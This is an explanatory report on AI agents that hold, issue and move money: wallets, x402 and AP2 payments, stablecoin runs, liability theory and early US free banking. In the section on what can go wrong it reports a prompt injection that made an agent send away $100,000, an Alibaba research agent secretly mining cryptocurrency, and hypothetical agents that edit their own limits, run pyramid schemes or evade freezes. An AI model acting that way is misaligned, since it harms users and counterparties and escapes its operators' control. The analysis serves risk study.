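# Risks from autonomous AI agents controlling payment systems and private money

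## How AI agents come to hold, issue and move money

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal. Until recently such software could recommend a purchase or a trade, but a person had to make the payment. During 2025 and 2026 several companies removed that step. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar called USDC, offer wallets that an agent can spend from. Google, Visa and the payments firm Stripe have built ways for agents to pay by card. The operator, the person or firm that deploys an agent and gives it access to money, can now set a budget once and take no part in later payments.

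Much of this spending uses private money, a means of payment that a private party issues. Nineteenth-century bank notes were one example, and stablecoins are another. Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin such as USDC holds a reserve of dollars and safe assets, and promises a dollar for each token a customer returns.

An AI agent can hold and spend funds, issue its own tokens, or run a payment rail, which is a system that moves money between other parties. An agent may have one of these powers without the others, and different people could stop it in each case.

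### Keys, wallets and reversal

A blockchain is a shared record of who owns which tokens, kept by many computers that agree on each change. Owning a token means controlling a private key, a long secret number. Wallet software uses the key to sign a transfer, and the network accepts any transfer with a valid signature, whoever or whatever produced it. A bank account needs a person or company as its holder, but anyone can create a blockchain account and move funds without registration or identification. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) singles out this feature as directly relevant to AI. Because a valid signature is enough to move funds, a wallet is only as safe as the cryptography behind its signatures. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) says that the two companies separately found weaknesses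 in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It names no algorithms, so the public cannot yet tell whether wallet signatures are affected.

Who can refuse a payment depends on where the wallet's key is kept. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes the wallets Coinbase launched in February 2026. The key stays in a sealed computing environment in Coinbase's infrastructure, and the AI model never has access to it. The operator caps spending per session and per transaction, and Coinbase's software blocks transfers it rates as high-risk. Coinbase calls these wallets non-custodial, meaning that the user controls the funds and the company does not, but the signing still happens on the company's machines. *Agent wallets* describes a similar product from Circle, in which the user keeps custody and the agent spends within limits without ever having access to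 the pieces of the key. To change a limit, the user must enter a one-time code that Circle sends by email, according to Circle's *Custom policies*. This is a sensible barrier, but a weak one if the agent can read the user's email.

The operator can instead leave the key with the agent, in a file or in memory on the machine where it runs. No company then checks payments before they go out. The operator can still write a spending limit into the agent's software, but an agent that can edit its own files may be able to change the limit. Anyone who copies the key can also take the money.

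Mistakes matter more on a blockchain because nobody can reverse a confirmed transfer. When a customer pays by card, the customer's bank settles with the merchant's bank under card network rules that let the customer dispute the charge afterwards. If the dispute succeeds, the bank takes the money back from the merchant's side in a chargeback. A blockchain transfer has no bank or card network in the middle to do this, so only the recipient can return the money, by making a new transfer. The issuer of a stablecoin can sometimes freeze tokens at a given address, as Circle can with USDC, but a freeze does not by itself repay the victim.

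Chargebacks may not work as well for payments by agents either. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research with the data firm Artemis, points out that dispute deadlines and evidence rules are suited to payments made at human speed from one clear order. An agent may make thousands of payments an hour, and some of the money may pass through a chain of other agents.

### What an agent can do alone, and who could stop it

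An agent with a funded wallet can pay any address, trade tokens and use smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move tokens by fixed rules. If a company keeps the wallet's key, it can refuse to sign transactions. Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* describes rules that Coinbase checks at every signature, such as a maximum of one ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) or a list of permitted trading pools. Circle's global transfer limit caps the USDC and euro tokens that an agent moves through Circle, but the agent can still call any smart contract, so Circle advises operators to add a list of approved contracts. If the agent keeps the key, the operator's best control is to put little money in the wallet.

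**Issuing tokens.** An agent can mint a token, meaning create new units of it, by writing or copying a short smart contract and publishing it with one signed transaction and a small fee. The contract fixes the token's name, its supply and who may mint more. No bank or regulator has to approve the transaction. According to Coinbase's *How it works*, sellers on the x402 system described below may accept any token in the common Ethereum format, so the new token can serve as payment, though merchants and exchanges can refuse it. Whoever controls the agent's wallet can block the contract before publication. Afterwards it runs for as long as the blockchain does, and only someone with a special key, if the code provides for one, can pause it. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" and rogue smart contracts among the dangers of joining AI to cryptocurrency, but they consider it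 an open research question which of these threats are realistic.

Making a token is much easier than making money that people trust. An issuer that promises a dollar for each token needs a reserve. Keeping that reserve in real dollars requires a bank account, and therefore a bank and a legal person to hold the account, while keeping it in other tokens requires neither.

**Running a payment rail.** The easiest part of a payment rail for an agent to run is a facilitator, the service that checks and submits payments in x402. Coinbase operated the first one in commercial use, but anyone may run another, according to Coinbase's *FAQ*. A facilitator has less power than a bank. It does not hold funds, as Cloudflare's *x402* notes, and it cannot change the amount or the recipient without invalidating the payer's signature. It could still delay payments or falsely report that a payment had gone through,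 and a seller who did not check the blockchain would then hand over goods without being paid. The seller's remedy is to switch to another facilitator. An agent that kept customers' balances on its own books, as many payment firms do, would pose a far more serious risk, because its errors would harm people who had not chosen to deploy it.

### A one-cent payment through x402

The name x402 comes from 402, a code that web engineers reserved in the 1990s for "Payment Required" but hardly used. Coinbase published the system in May 2025, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, now oversees it. An agent could use x402 to buy a weather forecast for one cent, for example.

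1. The agent requests the forecast from the seller's server.
2. The server answers with code 402, the price, the tokens it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent picks an option and its wallet signs a payment. **A spending limit sits here, if the operator has set one.**
4. The agent sends the request again with the signed payment attached.
5. The server passes the payment to a facilitator, which checks that it is valid.
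6. The server prepares the forecast, and the facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, where it settles in about a second.
7. The server delivers the forecast with a confirmation of payment.

A sample signed message in the developer documentation of Avalanche, a blockchain network, contains the two addresses, an amount of 10,000 units, a 65-second window in which the payment is valid, and a one-time number that prevents anyone from using the signature twice. Polygon's *How it works* explains that one USDC divides into a million units, so 10,000 units make one cent.

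None of these steps requires a person. Base's *Pay for services with x402*, written for developers on Coinbase's own blockchain, describes the payment with the words "No human approval needed". The seller sets the price and the protocol does not check whether it is fair, so protection against overcharging depends on the wallet's check at step 3. If that check only caps each transaction at one dollar, an agent could still make a thousand payments of 99 cents. A cap on total spending per session would prevent this, provided that the agent cannot open a new session.

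Payments in the two standard x402 schemes are "irreversible once executed", in Coinbase's words, and a refund depends on the seller's goodwill. *Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026) proposed a scheme for refundable payments, and the x402 project adopted the specification in May 2026. The scheme protects a buyer only where the seller offers it.

Fixed fees make cards impractical for very small purchases. *Who Pays the Agent?*, Harvey's 2026 report for the trading firm Keyrock, puts the fixed fee on a card payment at roughly 30 cents and the cost of settling a stablecoin payment on a cheap blockchain at a hundredth of a cent.

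### A $199 purchase through AP2

Card networks have the advantage for ordinary shopping, and several firms have adapted them to agents. Visa issues card credentials for agents and has a protocol that lets merchants recognise those agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most fully documented scheme. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, backed AP2's launch in September 2025. In April 2026, Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in.

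AP2 uses mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may do. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types, a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Either can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, covering one final purchase.

1. The user asks for the shoes. The agent drafts open mandates that name the shoe and the merchant, set a maximum of $200 and expire after an hour.
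2. **The human approval sits here.** A screen that must run on ordinary code, with no AI model behind it, shows the terms to the user, who confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. The user can then leave.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs an offer at $199.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that offer with a key of its own.
5. **The spending limit sits here.** The credential provider, for instance the digital wallet that stores the user's card, compares the $199 with the $200 maximum and the merchant with the permitted one. If they match, it releases a payment token for this purchase.
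6. The merchant checks the goods against the mandate and passes the token to its payment processor, which checks that the token belongs to this sale.
7. The bank that issued the card approves the payment, declines it or demands further proof from the user.

If the user stays present, they approve the purchase at the end instead, by signing for the exact goods and price. A merchant or credential provider that doubts the agent's authority can also require this approval by returning an error that brings the user back. AP2's *Payment Mandate* can set a maximum per payment, a total budget, a list of allowed payees and a number of permitted repeats.

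Unlike x402, AP2 has several parties other than the agent's wallet check the limit, and the bank can still refuse the payment. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* says the protocol aims to constrain agents "without them having to be inherently trustworthy". An AI may act as the credential provider or the payment processor, but the checks must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input.

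AP2 still relies on the agent, which it otherwise treats as a potential attacker, to prevent double purchases. The agent must not use the same open mandate for a second checkout until the first has failed. The documentation suggests, but does not require, putting the agent's key behind deterministic code that examines each mandate before signing. Mandates also don't protect users who approve vague terms. An agent with permission to spend $200 on "good running shoes" can buy bad ones for $199, and a chargeback might not succeed because the law on who is responsible for an agent's purchase remains unsettled.

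It is hard to judge how well this works in practice. Lumar (2026), a firm that tests websites for use by agents, found early pilots by late July 2026 but no verified use in production by an outside company. AP2 can also send payments through x402, in which case the mandate still limits the purchase but the buyer cannot get a chargeback.

### How much money agents move

The best-known count, by Harvey in the Keyrock report, is that agents settled 176 million payments worth over $73 million from May 2025 to April 2026. The average payment was about 41 cents, but a few larger payments raised it. The median was between one and ten cents, and 76% of payments were below the 30-cent card fee.

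Some of this is not commerce. According to bitfinance's *Your Software Is About to Start Paying Its Own Bills*, Keyrock itself warns that artificial activity may inflate the dollar volume by as much as half. Visa and Artemis tried to remove test payments and wash trades, in which one party pays itself to simulate demand, and found a much lower total. Coinbase's own count, reported in Spark's *x402*, falls in between. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) gives an unsourced figure for one recent month, apparently without removing test payments or wash trades.

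| Count | Period | Payments | Volume | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey (Keyrock) | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Coinbase, relayed by Spark | to April 2026 | 165 million | about $50 million | 30 cents |
| Visa and Artemis, adjusted | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| OpenZeppelin | 30 days, mid-2026 | 75 million | $24 million | 32 cents |

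The adjusted figure is probably the best guide to real demand up to April 2026. If OpenZeppelin's number is roughly right, activity has grown quickly since then, though from a base that Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) calls "incredibly small and experimental". These totals measure only what agents spend through such protocols. They leave out any tokens that agents have issued and the balances in agents' wallets, which determine how much can be lost if a key leaks.

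The market is small, and 98.6% of the payments in the Keyrock count, by number, settled in USDC, a stablecoin issued by one company, Circle. Harvey infers that nearly every paying agent depends on Circle's reserves, legal standing and software. A spending limit set in USDC offers no protection if USDC stops being worth a dollar.

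## What theory says can go wrong

A payment agent can fail because it makes a mistake, an outsider manipulates it, it pursues an aim its operator did not intend, or it does the same thing as many other agents at the same moment. Who loses money depends on what the agent controls. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) reports the cases of Lobstar Wilde, AIXBT and Alibaba below. The pyramid scheme is a hypothetical scenario from the same paper, and the other examples are also hypothetical.

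| Cause | The agent holds money | The agent issues a token | The agent runs a payment rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own error | Lobstar Wilde, an agent that meant to tip someone $100, sent tokens worth $450,000. | An agent converts an amount into millionths of a token twice, and mints a million times too many. | An agent marks payments as settled too early, and sellers hand over goods that nobody has paid for. |
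| Manipulation by outsiders | An attacker's injected command made the agent AIXBT send away ether worth $100,000. | A forged bank message convinces an agent that dollars have arrived, and it mints coins with nothing behind them. | A forged notice gives a new address for a merchant, and customers' payments go to the forger. |
| Aims its operator did not intend | An agent that Alibaba researchers were developing opened hidden network connections and mined cryptocurrency without any instruction to do so. | An agent with orders to increase its funds launches a pyramid scheme. | An agent with the goal of raising fee income delays ordinary payments so that customers pay for faster ones. |
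| Many agents acting alike | Thousands of agents read the same rumour about a stablecoin and sell it within seconds. | Several issuers' agents pick the same reserve asset and have to sell it on the same day. | Agents on separate rails block the same bank after one false alert, and payers have no alternative. |

How much each cause matters depends on how much the operator delegates. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains, sorts agents by autonomy. Conversational agents answer questions about a wallet and typically cannot spend from it. Instruction-following agents turn a command such as "swap one ether for USDC" into a transaction. Goal-directed agents, which are still largely experimental, receive an objective such as a higher return and plan the steps themselves. Error and manipulation become expensive once an agent can sign transactions.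 Unintended aims are mainly a problem with goal-directed agents, because the operator sets the objective but lets the agent choose how to reach it.

Marino and Juels describe two ways an agent can acquire harmful aims. Its developers may specify the objective badly, so that a harmful shortcut satisfies it, or training may leave the agent with objectives that nobody chose. Either way, the agent is likely to seek money, since money helps with almost any goal. They also consider deliberate misuse, in which the agent follows a malicious operator's instructions.

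A spending limit enforced outside the agent covers the first three rows of the first column fairly well. A wallet with a $500 limit will block a larger payment whether the agent has miscounted, acted on a forged message or adopted a bad plan. The limit does very little about the last row, because ten thousand agents can each sell $500 of a stablecoin, $5 million in total, without any of them exceeding it.

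### Whether blockchains make harm harder to stop

Marino and Juels make a stronger claim than that agents will sometimes lose money. They argue that access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates "categorically new" kinds of harm, which would not arise if the same agent had dollars in a bank. The argument starts from four properties of blockchains:

- **Sovereignty.** In general no bank or government can freeze an account or halt a transfer.
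- **Immutability.** Confirmed transfers and published smart contracts are permanent.
- **Pseudonymity.** Accounts have addresses but no names attached.
- **Trustless exchange.** A smart contract pays out automatically when its conditions hold, so two strangers can do business without trusting each other or relying on a court.

These properties produce three kinds of harm when combined with software that works at great scale and sometimes errs or misbehaves. Marino and Juels call these harms autonomy, anonymity and automaticity, and illustrate all three with a hypothetical pyramid scheme. An operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it sees fit, and the agent publishes a smart contract that defrauds investors.

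Autonomy means that the harm is hard to stop or undo. It follows from sovereignty and immutability, because nobody can delete the contract, and it may keep attracting victims after someone has switched the agent off. Anonymity follows from pseudonymity. Investigators who find the contract may be unable to trace it to the agent, so they don't know which machine to shut down or how many similar schemes other agents are running. Automaticity follows from trustless exchange and concerns accomplices. In the scenario, the agent bets its proceeds on the deaths of politicians and then publishes a contract that offers a bounty for killing them. Whoever claims the bounty doesn't have to trust the agent, or even know that it is an agent.

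Automaticity is the least convincing of the three. A contract can pay automatically only if it can verify that its conditions have been met. That may be easy for a stolen password, which software can test. For an event in the physical world, the contract depends on an outside data feed, and the feed's operators can refuse to serve it. The evidence for autonomy is stronger, because human fraudsters have already deployed pyramid-scheme contracts that have proved hard to remove.

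Marino and Juels concede that several things already make these harms milder. The operators of exchanges and cryptocurrency cash machines, and companies that keep customers' keys, can demand identification or refuse a transaction. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens. The public record of transactions sometimes exposes the person behind an address. Some smart contracts let a keyholder stop them, and the Ethereum network has rolled back transactions at least once. Several of the defences Marino and Juels propose, such as kill switches in contracts and reversible transactions, would extend these existing limits. Rollbacks are probably the least useful defence in practice, because the people who run a network's computers have to agree to each one. Agreement is conceivable after a single enormous theft but hard to imagine for a stream of small ones.

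They also consider the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator. They reply that agents have properties of their own: they multiply easily, make mistakes, adopt intermediate goals and may develop dangerous capabilities. Most of this shows that there could be more harm, but not that the harm would be of a new kind. The pyramid scheme does contain one new element, because there may be no fraudster to arrest and punish. The operator may not have intended any fraud, and the agent has no liberty or reputation to lose. Juels later co-edited the survey by Allen and colleagues, which is less alarmed in tone and describes AI and cryptocurrency as still in the very early stages of meaningful integration.

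A serious difficulty for the argument is that agents mostly use a currency its issuer can freeze. TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics firm, found that Circle's USDC made up 99.6% of the $52.68 million in x402 payments it measured. This money is not sovereign in Marino and Juels's sense, even if the blockchain beneath it is. If the pyramid contract collected USDC, Circle could freeze the balance, and the scheme would stop paying its creator.

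This evidence has limits. Some of the x402 traffic has little to do with agents. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, found that about $2.3 billion of the $2.59 billion that moved through the protocol in one August went to a single contract that people use to move USDC between blockchains. The agents that do use x402 mostly make small, lawful purchases. An agent evading control, whether on a criminal's orders or because of a fault in its training, could exchange its USDC for ether in seconds, probably before anyone at Circle knew of the address. A freeze would also leave the contract in place and able to collect other tokens.

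Money launderers still use stablecoins despite the freezes, which Marino and Juels take as a sign that freezing is a weak control. It could equally mean that wrongdoers do not reliably avoid coins that an issuer can freeze, because those coins are the useful ones. On balance, the argument describes a possible future better than it describes the present agent economy, where someone could usually intervene but might well be too late.

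### Runs and the advantage of being early

Agents that all depend on USDC are also exposed to a run, in which holders rush to redeem a coin or sell it before the others do. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) provides the standard theory. In its model, a bank invests deposits in projects that pay well if finished but return only the original outlay if interrupted. Some depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises a fixed sum to anyone who withdraws early and serves people in order of arrival until it has nothing left.

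This arrangement has two equilibria, meaning two patterns of behaviour in which each depositor does the best they can given what the others do. In one, only the people who need money withdraw, and the rest earn more by waiting. In the other, everyone withdraws because they expect everyone else to. Joining this run is rational for each depositor because the bank has promised more in total than its assets would fetch in a quick sale. A run can start without bad news about the assets, and Diamond and Dybvig write that the shift in expectations behind it "could depend on almost anything".

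A stablecoin can have the same weakness. Suppose a stablecoin has 100 units outstanding, each redeemable for one dollar. The issuer holds $80 in cash and $20 of assets that would sell for their full value in an orderly sale but only 75 cents on the dollar in a rushed one. The issuer can redeem every unit if it has time to sell the assets properly. If everyone redeems at once, it can raise only $80 plus $15, so the first 95 units redeemed get a dollar each and the last five get nothing.

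Those who wait are safe as long as the cash lasts. After that, every dollar paid out uses up $1.33 of assets.

| Units redeemed | Assets sold, at full value | Left for those who wait | Value of each remaining unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $0 | $20 for 20 units | $1.00 |
| 86 | $8 | $12 for 14 units | $0.86 |
| 92 | $16 | $4 for 8 units | $0.50 |
| 95 | $20 | nothing for 5 units | $0.00 |

A holder who expects everyone else to redeem has a 95% chance of getting a dollar by joining the queue at a random place, and no chance by waiting. If the holder expects nobody else to redeem, there is nothing to gain by redeeming. Depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's bank earn a return by waiting, but many stablecoins pay no interest, so their holders save only the cost of redeeming. If that cost is one cent, a holder who sees more than about a 1% chance of a full run does better to redeem at once. This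 case is exaggerated because people also hold the coin to use it, but it shows that a slight suspicion may be enough to start a run.

Diamond and Dybvig analyse suspending redemptions as one way to prevent a run. If the issuer commits to stop after 80 units, the remaining 20 holders still own $20 of assets. They lose time but no money, so they have no reason to hurry, and the run need never start. This works well when the issuer knows roughly how many people will really need their money. When it does not, suspension may prevent some of them from redeeming, and in the model only deposit insurance gives the best outcome. A government is the natural insurer because it can raise taxes to honour the promise.

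Stablecoins have no explicit insurance of this sort. Danielsson and Macrae (2026), in *Stablecoins are run-optimised instruments*, note that issuers rely on private controls such as freezes, blacklists and limits on redemption. They argue that these controls can make a run happen sooner, because holders leave early for fear of being locked in. The two arguments are compatible, because a suspension at a point fixed beforehand protects those who wait and so removes the reason to run, while a power that the issuer may use at any time, on unknown terms, gives holders a reason to run. Danielsson and Macrae doubt that issuers will voluntarily commit to suspensions in advance, since customers dislike them and rivals can promise not to have them. They think only a rule binding all issuers would work.

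Theory distinguishes a run caused by belief alone from two other problems. The first is that the reserve may be worth less than the coins, which can happen when an issuer takes more risk to earn higher interest. TerraUSD, which collapsed in May 2022, never had an adequate reserve. The second is that the reserve may be sound but inaccessible because the banks are closed or a system is down. Any of the three problems can set off the others. A weekend closure might start a run, and the run might force sales at prices that leave a healthy issuer insolvent.

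An agent that issued its own coin would be vulnerable in all of these ways. Without a bank account, it would have to keep its reserve in other tokens, whose prices tend to fall in the same conditions that make holders nervous. If the $20 of assets in the example sold for 25 cents on the dollar, 15 holders would get nothing.

### When the holders are software

Most stablecoin owners cannot redeem their coins with the issuer, so they sell them to someone else. Authorised firms keep the price close to a dollar by buying coins below a dollar and redeeming them at a dollar. According to Danielsson and Macrae, private individuals leave a stablecoin slowly because of identity checks and banking hours, institutions leave faster, and trading software on the blockchain leaves fastest. The software's quickest way out is to swap one stablecoin for another, which takes seconds at any hour, but the reserve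 is held in markets and banks that close at night.

In the example above, suppose a false report about the issuer appears on a Saturday. If the holders are people, perhaps 30 of them ask for their money by Monday evening. The cash covers them, and the issuer has two days to publish its accounts and arrange an orderly sale of the $20. If the holders are agents that react in seconds, all 100 may ask for their money before anyone at the issuer has read the report. The reserve is the same, but the issuer no longer has time to correct the report or get a fair price for the $20. Operators also have a reason to cut back on checks, because an agent that takes ten seconds to react is late if the others take five.

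Fast software can also steady a stablecoin. An agent that verifies the reserve in seconds and buys coins at 97 cents from panicked sellers earns three cents on each and supports the price. Danielsson and Macrae accept that AI improves monitoring in normal conditions. They argue that the same systems make extreme events worse, because an institution under stress stops seeking profit and tries to survive, and speed then matters most.

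Similarity among holders may be more dangerous than speed. Suppose each of the 100 holders runs an AI model that has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless report for an alarming one. If the mistakes are independent, about five holders redeem, the issuer pays them from cash, and the chance that more than 80 err is practically zero. If all 100 run the same model on the same news feed, and it misleads all of them or none, there is a 5% chance that everyone redeems at once. The average number of mistaken redemptions is five in both cases, and a supervisor who tested the agents one by one would find no difference.

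Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Two copies of one model may act differently because their operators gave them different instructions or because their outputs vary at random, while agents built on different models may act alike because they read the same news feed. Better information can also make matters worse. Holders disagree when they see different, unclear evidence, so they exit at different times. But if they all see the same clear signal, each can predict what the others will do, and a calm market can abruptly turn into a run.

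Economists who study financial stability expect AI to push markets in this direction. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, slides for an event at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, lists four channels through which AI could endanger the financial system, based on his work with Uthemann:

- the system's own responses, as participants react to each other's moves;
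- the objectives that people give AI systems, and the speed at which the systems pursue them;
- strategic complementarity, where an action such as selling pays better the more others take it;
- monoculture, where many firms depend on the same few models.

Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and that most institutions will probably run the same ones. He includes public authorities, except the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model. If he is right, a supervisor's model could produce the same wrong reading of a crisis as the models it is supposed to check.

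Danielsson also doubts that anyone could simply switch the systems off, because institutions come to depend on them and a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. For example, a kill switch that stopped every agent trading a stablecoin would stop the agents buying at 97 cents as well as those selling.

All these arguments rest on models and analogy. Fast automated crashes have happened, such as the one in US shares in May 2010, but they involved simpler software, and researchers have only begun to test AI agents directly in simulations such as *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026). The amounts are also small so far. Danielsson and Macrae put all stablecoins at about $310 billion in February 2026, including $73 billion of USDC, and do not yet regard them as a significant source of crises. Keyrock counted $73 million in spending by agents over a year, a thousandth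 of the USDC in circulation. At that scale, shopping agents could hardly start a run on USDC, though they could certainly be caught in one. The trading and treasury software of large holders is more likely to start a run.

### Operators who cannot pay

When an agent harms someone else, the usual remedy is to make the responsible party pay, which also gives that party a reason to be careful. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this fails when the party has too little money. In its example, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat a judgment for $100,000 the same as one for $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose.

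Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the harm. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. A party that weighs only average costs and has assets *y* smaller than *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. The smaller *y* is, the less care the party takes, and if *y* is small enough, it takes none.

Suppose Shavell's party operates a payment agent, and a safeguard costing $5,000 would cut the chance of the $100,000 loss from 20% to 10%. The operator's incentive depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the operator must pay for any harm the agent causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care, which here means going without the safeguard.

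| Expected cost | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| To everyone together | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| To the operator, strict liability | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| To the operator, negligence rule | $6,000 | $5,000 |

Society is better off if the operator buys the safeguard, but under strict liability the operator saves $2,000 by going without it. (If the operator pays the $5,000 out of its own $30,000, it has less left to lose and the $8,000 falls to $7,500, but the choice is the same.) Under the negligence rule the operator buys the safeguard, because doing so removes its liability. Shavell proved that negligence rules generally continue to induce care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. In this example, though, an operator with less than $25,000 would skip the safeguard under either rule. A negligence rule also requires a court to know what counts as proper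 care for a payment agent, and there is little settled practice to go by.

Shavell's second result is about whether an operator deploys the agent at all. An operator who expects to earn $7,000 from the unprotected agent will deploy it because the expected penalty is only $6,000, even though the expected harm to others is $20,000.

The theory applies to some agents more than others. An agent that only spends its operator's money mostly endangers the operator, who therefore has a strong reason to be careful. The problem arises when other people bear the losses, as they do when an agent issues a coin to the public or holds customers' balances. A company with $1,000 in capital can deploy an agent that mints a million dollars' worth of tokens, because minting costs so little. Keeping little money in the agent's wallet protects the operator but not the coin holders or customers, and it may even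 leave less for them to recover.

Some evidence suggests that poor defendants behave as Shavell predicted. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies his theory to the most advanced AI systems, cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the effect. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the same problem in firms that sell legal advice from AI. Many are young companies with limited funds, and the harm they could do to clients far exceeds what they own. Neither covers payment agents, but start-ups that offer them may well be in the same position.

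In the extreme case, nobody can usefully trace an agent's actions to a legally accountable person or institution. The essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, by soniafpearson, calls such an agent untethered. Its owner may have died, may have released it on purpose, or may be a shell company with nothing to seize. Since agents cannot legally own assets, a court has nothing to take from the agent either. The essay concludes that requiring an agent to hold money would make it careful only if it kept one identity over time, valued money, and could not put its money beyond a court's reach.

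These conditions are hard to meet. A person who runs a company feels its losses, but the software that made a bad payment may have no lasting connection with the account that pays the fine. According to the essay, such a system would restrain agents that mostly behave well already but do little about malicious ones, and teaching agents to care about money could make them greedier. Compensation is a more modest and achievable aim, because it requires only that the money exists and that a court can reach it. USDC in a known wallet would be easier for a court to reach than ether whose key only the agent holds.

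Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose keeping a person legally tied to each agent through a special kind of company with a human owner on record. The owner would have limited liability, which seems to encourage putting as little money as possible into the company. They answer that existing doctrines already let courts hold the owners of such companies liable in some circumstances, and that the protection would encourage people to register their agents. They would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. Whether limited liability is a good trade for registration depends on how much money the company must hold, because registration identifies a defendant but does not ensure that it can pay.

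Shavell considered several remedies, and each has a drawback. Extending liability to a richer party works if that party can control what the agent does. Direct safety rules are only as good as the regulator's knowledge. A minimum asset requirement ensures that operators have something to lose, but it excludes some who should be allowed to operate. In his example, a chemical plant could cause millions of dollars of damage, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected loss is only $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude firms that could comfortably cover that expected loss.

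Compulsory insurance avoids this, since a firm needs only enough money for the premium. It has to be compulsory because a poor operator has little reason to buy it. In the $30,000 example, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that the operator could never have been made to cover. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) adds that insurance tends to improve care when the insurer can observe it, and to weaken care when the insurer cannot. This matters a great deal for agents. An insurer can check whether a spending limit exists and whether the agent can change it, but will find it far harder to judge how a model responds to a message designed to deceive it. A record of past losses is little help if the operator can close one company and deploy the same agent from another.

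## Private bank notes in the United States and Canada

Nineteenth-century lawmakers tried several of Shavell's remedies on private issuers of money. They made banks deposit assets with the state, made shareholders liable for losses beyond their investment, and closed banks that broke their promises to pay. By 1860, eighteen US states let anyone who met fixed conditions open a bank and issue notes, which were paper promises to pay the bearer in specie (gold or silver coin). This was called free banking because no legislature or regulator had to approve each new bank. Notes in one state lost perhaps half their value within three years, while yearly losses in another became too small for most people to notice. Because the states wrote different rules, their records offer unusually direct evidence on what protects holders of private money.

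### How a free bank issued notes

Dwyer (1996), in *Wildcat Banking, Banking Panics, and Free Banking in the United States*, gives a simplified balance sheet for a free bank.

| Assets | | Liabilities | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds deposited with the state | $50,000 | Notes | $50,000 |
| Loans to stockholders | $15,000 | Equity capital | $50,000 |
| Specie | $5,000 | | |
| Other loans | $30,000 | | |
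| Total | $100,000 | Total | $100,000 |

The owners of this bank have promised $50,000 of capital but still owe $15,000 of it, recorded as loans to stockholders. The bank deposits $50,000 of government bonds, usually those of US states, with the state banking authority. An official signs $50,000 of notes and hands them to the bank, which lends or spends them. The bank earns interest on the bonds but pays none to the holders of its notes. *A brief history of bank notes in the United States* (Carlson, 2026) identifies this difference as the source of profit.

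Anyone could take a note to the bank and demand specie at par, the note's full face value. If the bank did not pay within a grace period, the state closed it, sold the bonds and divided the proceeds among the holders in proportion to their notes. The bank also had to maintain the value of the bonds it had deposited. If the bonds in the example fell by a fifth to $40,000, the bank had to add $10,000 of bonds or withdraw $10,000 of notes. If it did neither, the state closed it, and holders received 80 cents on the dollar and could sue for the rest. Stockholders often had double liability, so a court could make each pay a second sum equal to the capital they had subscribed.

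This bank could suffer a run because it held only $5,000 of specie against $50,000 of notes. But a run did less damage than in the earlier stablecoin example, where every early redemption left less for those who waited. Here the first people to redeem their notes took specie, and the state still held the bonds for everyone else.

Notes were worth somewhat less far from the bank that issued them. A New Yorker with $100 in notes from Indiana might get $98.50 for them, a discount that usually covered the cost and delay of sending them back. Publications called banknote reporters listed the going price of each bank's notes, and new banks faced larger discounts because they had no record of redeeming theirs. Rolnick and Weber (1987), in *Explaining the Demand for Free Bank Notes*, found that prices reflected the expected value of the assets behind the notes. The public therefore had ways to judge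 notes, but according to Carlson, merchants had to keep track of which ones their local banks would take and at what discount, which added notably to the cost of doing business.

### Michigan and New York

Michigan passed the first free banking law in 1837, and the system collapsed almost at once. Banks could secure their notes with mortgages on land in the state or with personal bonds, which were guarantees signed by local landowners. The land was worth far less than its appraised value, and the guarantees were worth only what the guarantors could pay. Soon after the law passed, banks across the country stopped paying out gold and silver coin. Michigan's legislature allowed its own banks to do the same, so for a time new banks could open without yet having to redeem their notes. The state had 9 banks in January 1837, 18 in December, 40 in February 1838 and 9 again by September 1839.

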